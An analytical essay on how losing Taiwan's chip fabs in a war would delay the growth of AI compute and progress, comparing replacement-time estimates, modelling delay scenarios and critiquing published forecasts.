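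A war over Taiwan would also threaten the fabs that are supposed to fill the gap. Samsung's most advanced fabs are in South Korea, as are the two largest makers of the memory that AI accelerators need. In Bloomberg Economics' war scenario, fighting disrupts ports in Japan and South Korea, and South Korean GDP falls by 23% in a year. The supply of chips for advanced electronics outside China falls by 75%, compared with 62% from losing Taiwan's output alone. Surviving fabs would have to quadruple the remaining supply to restore the old total, although part of the loss should reverse once shipping resumes.

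Some of the surviving output would not be available to everyone. Bloomberg Economics assumes that China would stop exporting chips in a war, which would remove another 32% of the world's capacity for older types. The essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* expects Chinese chip production to hold up better than most, because it would be hard to stop without bombing the fabs. World output could then recover while the United States and its allies still had a severe shortage. If China's fabs ran out of foreign parts, supply to the United States and its allies could instead recover while world output stayed low.

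### Who would want the chips, and who would pay for new fabs

After hard drive makers regained their capacity in 2012, customers wanted fewer drives. A war over Taiwan could reduce demand by much more. Bloomberg Economics estimates that such a war would lower world GDP by 9.6% in the first year, and warns that a stock market crash and a slump in AI investment could make the loss larger than its model implies.

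Lower demand would help AI companies in the first year, because people buying fewer phones would free up wafers for other uses, but it could hurt them over several years, because chip makers fund new fabs with the revenue they expect to earn. If AI investment collapsed, chip output might stay below its earlier trend even after engineers had solved every technical problem. Shipment data alone could then make weak demand look like a permanent loss of production, as with hard drives.

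Uncertainty about whether Taiwan's fabs would come back could also discourage investment. Stratechery notes that nearly all of a foundry's costs are investment costs, which don't fall if customers disappear. Wei said that investing carelessly would be "a big disaster" for TSMC, even with record demand for AI chips. A rival that started building a fab during a blockade would risk finishing it just as Taiwan's fabs came back online, so a loss that looked temporary might delay replacement more than a clearly permanent one. A government could remove much of this risk by promising to buy the chips at a fixed price. Otherwise, the pause would include the time companies spend waiting to see how the conflict ends.

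### Why estimates of the replacement time differ

Published estimates range from three years to fifteen, but they do not all measure the recovery of the same thing.

| Estimate | What recovers | Assumption that matters most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 3 years, by BCG and SIA | The capacity of Taiwan's foundries as it was around 2021 | Skilled people and machines are available |
| A handful of years, by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | The supply of chips for advanced AI | Rivals are already full and need time to adapt designs |
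| Perhaps 15 years, cited in *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* | World production of microprocessors | Most of the know-how disappears with the fabs |

BCG and SIA estimated in 2021 that replacing Taiwan's foundries would take at least three years and $350 billion, or about $117 billion a year, more than twice what TSMC planned to spend in 2026. The estimate covers all of Taiwan's foundries, including those that use mature processes, but it only restores the capacity of 2021. TSMC has grown a lot since, so replacement would now cost more. Even if it took only three years, output would just be back at its old level, three years behind where it would otherwise have been. Three years is the shortest estimate in the table, even though SIA was campaigning for $50 billion in federal subsidies at the time and had an interest in exaggerating the cost and delay.

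Allyn-Feuer and Sanders arrive at a longer delay by working through the steps needed to fill an order for AI chips. Nvidia would have to bid for Samsung's capacity, Samsung would have to get out of existing commitments, engineers at both companies would have to adapt the chips, and new fabs would have to take on the rest of TSMC's customers. Their estimate depends on how much of Samsung's capacity AI companies could get. In 2023 they doubted that Nvidia could outbid Apple. That doubt is weaker now that AI revenue has grown, but they also foresaw that if AI companies already filled both TSMC's and Samsung's fabs, losing TSMC would leave them no other capacity to move to.

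The 15-year estimate, from 2022, combines a fall in production to the levels of the early 2000s with a very slow recovery. A fall that deep is hard to reconcile with the capacity figures. Shipments of integrated circuits have grown by an average of 9.4% a year, so going back 20 years would mean losing about 83% of them. Taiwan's share of less advanced logic chips is 31%, and even Bloomberg Economics' war scenario, with China's exports gone and shipping disrupted, cuts output in industries that use older chips by 65%. At the long-run growth rate, a drop of that size is equivalent to going back about 12 years. The technology would not return to the early 2000s either, since Samsung and Intel already run processes many generations newer.

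The slow recovery is easier to defend, because the argument is that rivals cannot buy TSMC's skill in reaching high yields and would have to learn it through practice. But for recovery to take fifteen years, Samsung, Intel and TSMC's overseas staff would have to learn very slowly from the advanced fabs they already run. SMIC had fewer advantages and lost access to many foreign machines in 2020, yet it supplied a 7 nm phone processor in 2023. A commenter on the essay also argues that the estimate is out of date, because Arizona now produces chips and governments have started to address some weak points in the supply chain.

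Estimates of how soon a rival could match TSMC's best process are not estimates of how soon it could replace TSMC's volume. A company might make a few thousand excellent chips long before it could replace that volume, and it could replace much of the volume with slightly older chips before it matched the technology.

All these estimates also depend on when the loss happens. Tom's Hardware cites an SIA projection that Taiwan's share of chips made with processes below 10 nm will fall to 47% by 2032, with the United States at 28%. If the loss happened then, factories elsewhere would have to grow 1.9-fold to restore the old total, instead of 2.6-fold on the 2024 figures. At 22% a year, that would take a little over three years instead of nearly five.

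## How does each shape change a projection of AI compute?

If deliveries of new AI chips stopped for a year, the world's AI compute would fall a year behind its projected path. If deliveries only stopped growing for that year, it would fall about three months behind. How output recovers in the following years matters more. Three years after a loss of 90% of one year's output, the delay could be four months or over two years, depending on the recovery.

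### Baselines from 2025 and 2026

The growth rate of 2.25-fold a year used above comes from Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress. Dean counts compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the performance of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2024. The figures for 2025 to 2027 are forecasts, in millions of H100-equivalents:

| Year | Output during the year | Stock at the end of the year |
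| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 2 | 4 |
| 2024 | 5 | 8.5 |
| 2025 | 11 | 18 |
| 2026 | 25 | 40 |
| 2027 | 60 | 100 |

The growth rate combines a 1.35-fold yearly improvement in chips with 1.65-fold yearly growth in their number. Advanced packaging and the fast memory that AI chips need limit the growth in number. Dean did not expect wafers to be a limit before 2028, because AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm lines in 2023 and would use no more than about 40% in 2027. After that, wafer supply would slow growth in the number of chips to about 1.25-fold a year. Because chips would also keep improving, compute output would grow about 1.7-fold a year.

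The forecast for 2025 was roughly right. In January 2026, *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, put the stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI counts only chips from the largest designers and measures performance slightly differently from the forecast.

Growth has since slowed. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the stock of AI compute had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and it estimates that the stock tripled in 2025. In November 2026, its *Data Insights* reported that total capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. The compute sold each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023, but *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that it had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI notes that they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull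 before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, projects that growth in AI compute will keep slowing, from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031, with the supply of EUV machines as the main limit. World AI compute would grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031. Gigawatts measure the electricity that data centres can draw, so they leave out improvements in performance per watt. Those improvements add roughly 20% a year in Dean's forecast, so 1.25-fold growth in gigawatts would be about 1.5-fold in H100-equivalents.

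### The first year

Suppose the stock of AI compute is 100 on the day of the shock and would have grown 2.25-fold over the next year without the shock. On that day, the industry is adding compute at a rate of 100 × ln 2.25, or about 81 a year. Without the shock, it would add 125 over the year, more than 81 because output would keep rising.

| Output in the year after the shock | Chips added | Stock after a year | Delay |
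| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 125 | 225 | |
| Flat at the rate on the day of the shock | 81 | 181 | 3 months |
| 90% of the year's output lost | 12.5 | 112.5 | 10 months |
| None | 0 | 100 | 12 months |

The delay is how much later the stock reaches a given level than it would have in the baseline. The baseline would have reached 181 after ln 1.81 / ln 2.25 = 0.73 years, so a stock of 181 after a full year is about three months late. If the baseline grew 2.5-fold a year, which is closer to Epoch AI's latest figure, a year of flat output would cause a delay of three and a half months.

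These figures leave out retirements, as do the estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, because recent deliveries make up most of the stock while sales grow quickly. At 2.25-fold annual growth, only 9% of all chips ever delivered are more than three years old. Retirements matter more once deliveries stop. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts a chip's typical life at three to six years. If every chip lasted exactly three years and no new ones arrived, the stock would fall by 12% after one year, 39% after two and 100% after three. If every chip lasted six years, the stock would fall by only 8% after three. Owners would probably keep old chips running longer in a shortage, so the six-year case is the better guide.

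Even if chips lasted only three years, retiring old ones would lengthen the delay caused by a year without deliveries from 12 months to about 14. Retirements become a serious problem when supply stays close to zero for several years.

Losing a fab would also take months to affect data centres, and Epoch AI notes that delivered chips may take even longer to come online. If Taiwan's fabs stopped, chips already outside Taiwan would keep adding to the installed stock for a while.

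### Three years later

The next table follows the stock for three years, again without retirements. The 90% level drop represents losing nearly all AI chip production, and the 62% drop represents losing Taiwan's share of leading-edge capacity. In both the pause and the catch-up, the industry loses 90% of its first-year output, then produces the baseline's first-year output in the second year. In the third year, output stays one year behind the baseline in the pause but returns to the baseline in the catch-up. The last two columns repeat the calculation for a baseline that grows 1.5-fold a year.

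| Shape | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Delay in year 3 | Year 3, slower baseline | Delay, slower baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 225 | 506 | 1,139 | | 338 | |
| Level drop of 90% | 113 | 141 | 204 | 25 months | 124 | 30 months |
| Level drop of 62% | 148 | 254 | 495 | 12 months | 190 | 17 months |
| Growth pause of one year | 113 | 238 | 519 | 12 months | 230 | 11 months |
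| Catch-up in year 3 | 113 | 238 | 870 | 4 months | 268 | 7 months |

After three years, a 62% level drop and a one-year pause cause almost the same delay if growth is fast, but the drop causes half a year more delay if growth is slower. The delay from a level drop is still increasing in year 3, because the stock includes chips made before the shock. For the 90% drop, it would eventually reach 34 months on the fast baseline and 68 months on the slower one. A forecaster who expects growth to slow, as Europe 2031 does, should therefore worry more about a lasting loss of capacity, even though each percentage shortfall in the table is smaller on the slower baseline.

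The catch-up row is the most attractive, but it is the hardest to believe on the fast baseline because output would have to rise fivefold between the second and third years. On the slower baseline, output would have to rise 2.25-fold, a much smaller jump but still faster than that industry's normal growth.

The level drops are also more optimistic than they look, because they assume the surviving producers grow at the old rate from the first day. On that assumption, the survivors of a 90% drop would expand output tenfold in 2.8 years, returning it to its old level. If their output grew by only 22% a year instead, as integrated circuit shipments did in 2021, the delay after three years would be 30 months and would lengthen by most of a year every year. This is a slope change, the natural result if new fabs are slow to build.

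A leading AI company could lose less time than the world as a whole. In Dean's forecast, such a company's compute grows 3.4-fold a year, because the world's stock grows and the company's share of it also grows 1.5-fold. If chip deliveries stopped for a year and the company's share kept rising at that rate, its compute would still grow 1.5-fold and it would fall eight months behind the forecast. But it would have to buy or rent the chips from someone else, and other companies would want them too.

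### What "recovered in nine months" means for AI

In a fast-growing industry, output can regain its pre-shock level and still be far below its baseline, the level it would have reached without the shock. This is easy to miss when drawing on past shocks, because the difference was small for hard drives. In an industry that grows 4% a year, output that regains its old level after nine months is 3% below the baseline, a gap that most shipment estimates are too rough to show. In an industry that grows 2.25-fold a year, the same recovery leaves output 46% below the baseline. AI chip output would have to be 84% higher than before the shock to be back on its baseline after nine months.

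A projection that dips and rejoins its old curve nine months later therefore assumes a large expansion, and the floods provide no evidence that an industry could expand that much.

Better chip designs might close part of the gap without new factories. If wafer output returned to its old level after nine months while chip designs kept improving 1.35-fold a year, compute output would be 32% below trend instead of 46%. But some of that improvement comes from newer production processes. Dean attributes a 1.7-fold gain in one coming Nvidia generation to TSMC's move from a 5 nm-class process to 3 nm. If AI companies had to use an older process elsewhere, chips might get worse for a time.

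### Copying the flood or counting the years to rebuild

Compared with the last quarter before the floods, hard drive shipments were 30% lower in the first quarter after them, 17% lower in the second and 10% lower in the third. One way to apply this to AI is to treat the percentages as shortfalls from the baseline projection, with no shortfall from the fourth quarter on. Another is to apply them to AI chip output in the quarter before the shock, let output return to that level in the fourth quarter, and then resume growth of 2.25-fold a year. Both methods fit the hard drive figures because that industry was growing only 4% a year, so its baseline would have stayed close to the pre-flood level over those nine months.

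The alternative is to ignore the flood and start from the time needed to replace the lost capacity. The shortest published estimate for replacing Taiwan's foundries is three years. In the table's scenarios, output stays at 38% or 10% of its pre-shock rate for those three years, then returns to its old level and resumes its old growth.

| Basis of the estimate | Delay after one year | Delay after three years | Eventual delay |
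| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flood, copied as a shortfall from the baseline | 1 month | 6 days | None |
| Flood, copied as a return to level | 5 months | 10 months | 12 months |
| Three years to rebuild, 38% survives | 8 months | 26 months | 36 months |
| Three years to rebuild, 10% survives | 11 months | 33 months | 36 months |

The delay after three years is six days under one copy of the flood and ten months under the other. The flood data can't settle which copy to use, because the choice concerns growth that the hard drive industry did not have. Copying the yearly shortfalls instead (17%, 24% and 25% from 2012 to 2014) would give a delay of just under four months, but those shortfalls include the effect of weak demand for PCs, which doesn't belong in a forecast about factories.

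The second copy is a reasonable starting point if the fabs survive and can be repaired, but the replacement time is a better basis if they are gone. How much capacity survives matters a great deal in the first year but not to the eventual delay.

AI companies might shorten the delay by taking wafers from phone and computer makers. If AI chips used a fifth of leading-edge wafers before the shock, as in the earlier example, those wafers would allow about 15 months of growth at the 1.65-fold rate in Dean's forecast. After that, growth would again have to wait for new fabs. If AI's share had already reached 40%, even all the surviving capacity would not quite restore the old output of AI chips.

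### How forecasters have treated a loss of Taiwan

Most published projections hold only if Taiwan's fabs keep running, whether or not they mention it. Dean's production model relies on TSMC for wafers and packaging. Europe 2031 discusses shortages of EUV machines, memory and packaging but doesn't mention Taiwan. It estimates that about 700 EUV machines could make enough chips for 780 to 870 gigawatts of AI compute from 2026 to 2031, and takes half of that as a conservative limit. If half the machines were in Taiwan and were lost at the start of that period, the same calculation would lower that limit to 195 to 220 gigawatts, below the 370 gigawatts it projects.

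*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* gives the overall forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, as an example of this omission. In AI 2027, China's leaders consider an invasion or blockade of Taiwan only in response to America's lead in compute. In another scenario, a blockade comes as late as 2034, in response to American cyberattacks on Chinese AI development. The essay argues that a war could start earlier for reasons unrelated to AI. When the essay was published, bettors on the site Manifold put the chance of an invasion at about 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. The essay's author thought the first figure somewhat high and had bet against it.

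The essay accepts that a model may leave such shocks out if the forecaster says so and ideally gives a probability. Averaging the futures with and without a shock into one curve would be less useful. Suppose there is a 20% chance of losing Taiwan's fabs today, with 38% of output surviving and three years to rebuild. After three years, the stock is 1,139 without the loss and 192 with it. The weighted average of 950 is less than three months behind the baseline and describes neither outcome.

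*Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, tries to model the shock by simulating two fictional companies from AI 2027, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. It assumes that an invasion would cut the flow of new chips to American AI companies by a factor of 12 to 18. Its code divides OpenBrain's monthly additions by a number N. A comment in the code says N is unknown and suggests trying several values, but the code runs only with 18.

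After the cut, OpenBrain's additions keep growing 3.4-fold a year, so the cut is a 94% level drop in the flow of chips. Additions regain their old level after about 28 months. This is sooner than the shortest estimate for replacing Taiwan's foundries, even though the simulation includes no new fabs.

The code also multiplies OpenBrain's compute by 2.5 on the day of the invasion, on the assumption that the American government transfers rival companies' chips to OpenBrain. That increase equals nine months of ordinary growth, so OpenBrain has more compute for the first ten months after the invasion than it would have had in peacetime. In the version where progress is proportional to compute, the invasion comes in month 18 and OpenBrain reaches its target after 25 months, compared with 29 without the invasion. The assumed transfer therefore more than makes up for the loss of nearly all new chips,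 at least until OpenBrain reaches that target.

The essay says that an invasion would force both countries to rely on domestic chips, but DeepCent loses nothing in the code. The essay's finding that the two companies have done equal amounts of computing after 41 months depends on DeepCent being spared. If the code had also divided DeepCent's additions by 18, OpenBrain would still have more than three times as much compute after 41 months. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* is more cautious about who would come out ahead, because China also gets much of its compute from Taiwan.

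### From less compute to slower AI progress

A delay in compute may delay what AI systems can do by a different amount. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) offers one way to convert between the two delays. It measures ability by time horizon, a metric developed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months.

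They start from two equations:

Y = F(A·C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is the compute used for training, A is the efficiency of the algorithms, and E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. In the second equation, experiments are the only input to better algorithms, and β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find. Eventually, A grows at λ/β times the rate of E. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of research compute, the growth rate of the time horizon is a constant multiple of the growth rate of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the time horizon.

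Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in training compute but share nearly the same algorithms. Time horizons increased with compute roughly as the model requires, over about four orders of magnitude. The curve flattened somewhat for the largest models, and the researchers don't regard the test as decisive.

They then applied the rule to OpenAI's spending plans, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI systems would then complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033. If compute kept to its old trend, they would do so in 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. The 2029 and 2033 dates both depend on a trend measured up to 2025, so the length of the delay is more useful than either date.

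The slowdown in this forecast comes from spending and is a slope change, so harder milestones slip further. If compute growth halves, a milestone one year away moves to two years and one four years away moves to eight. If a growth pause instead leaves compute following its old path one year late, every distant milestone arrives about one year late, whatever the values of λ and β. The four-year gap therefore does not apply to a loss of chip factories unless that loss permanently slows growth.

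In the short run, a pause in compute growth would probably delay progress by less than its full length, because researchers could still run experiments on the chips they had. Whitfill and colleagues leave out this adjustment period, which matters little while compute grows quickly but more when growth stops. For example, if β is 1, a constant amount of experimental compute improves algorithms by a constant amount each year. They estimate that algorithms have been improving about 3.5-fold a year, so in the first year of flat compute, algorithms would still improve about 2.3-fold.

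The larger uncertainty is whether compute limits research at all. The model rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve algorithms so quickly that progress accelerates without more chips. If AI researchers could replace much of the experimental compute, a chip shortage would delay progress less than the model predicts. With human researchers added to the equations, halving compute growth still slows the time horizon's growth by about 45%, compared with 50% without them. If compute has diminishing returns, as the flattening curve may indicate, the delays are longer, and AI would become able to do one-week tasks seven years late instead of two.

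The conversion also uses one company's research compute, while a supply shock affects the world's stock. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total compute rose from 386,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 1.7 million in 2025, faster than the world's stock grew. In a shortage, a company could protect its progress for a time by moving chips from serving customers to research, but it would lose revenue that pays for new chips.
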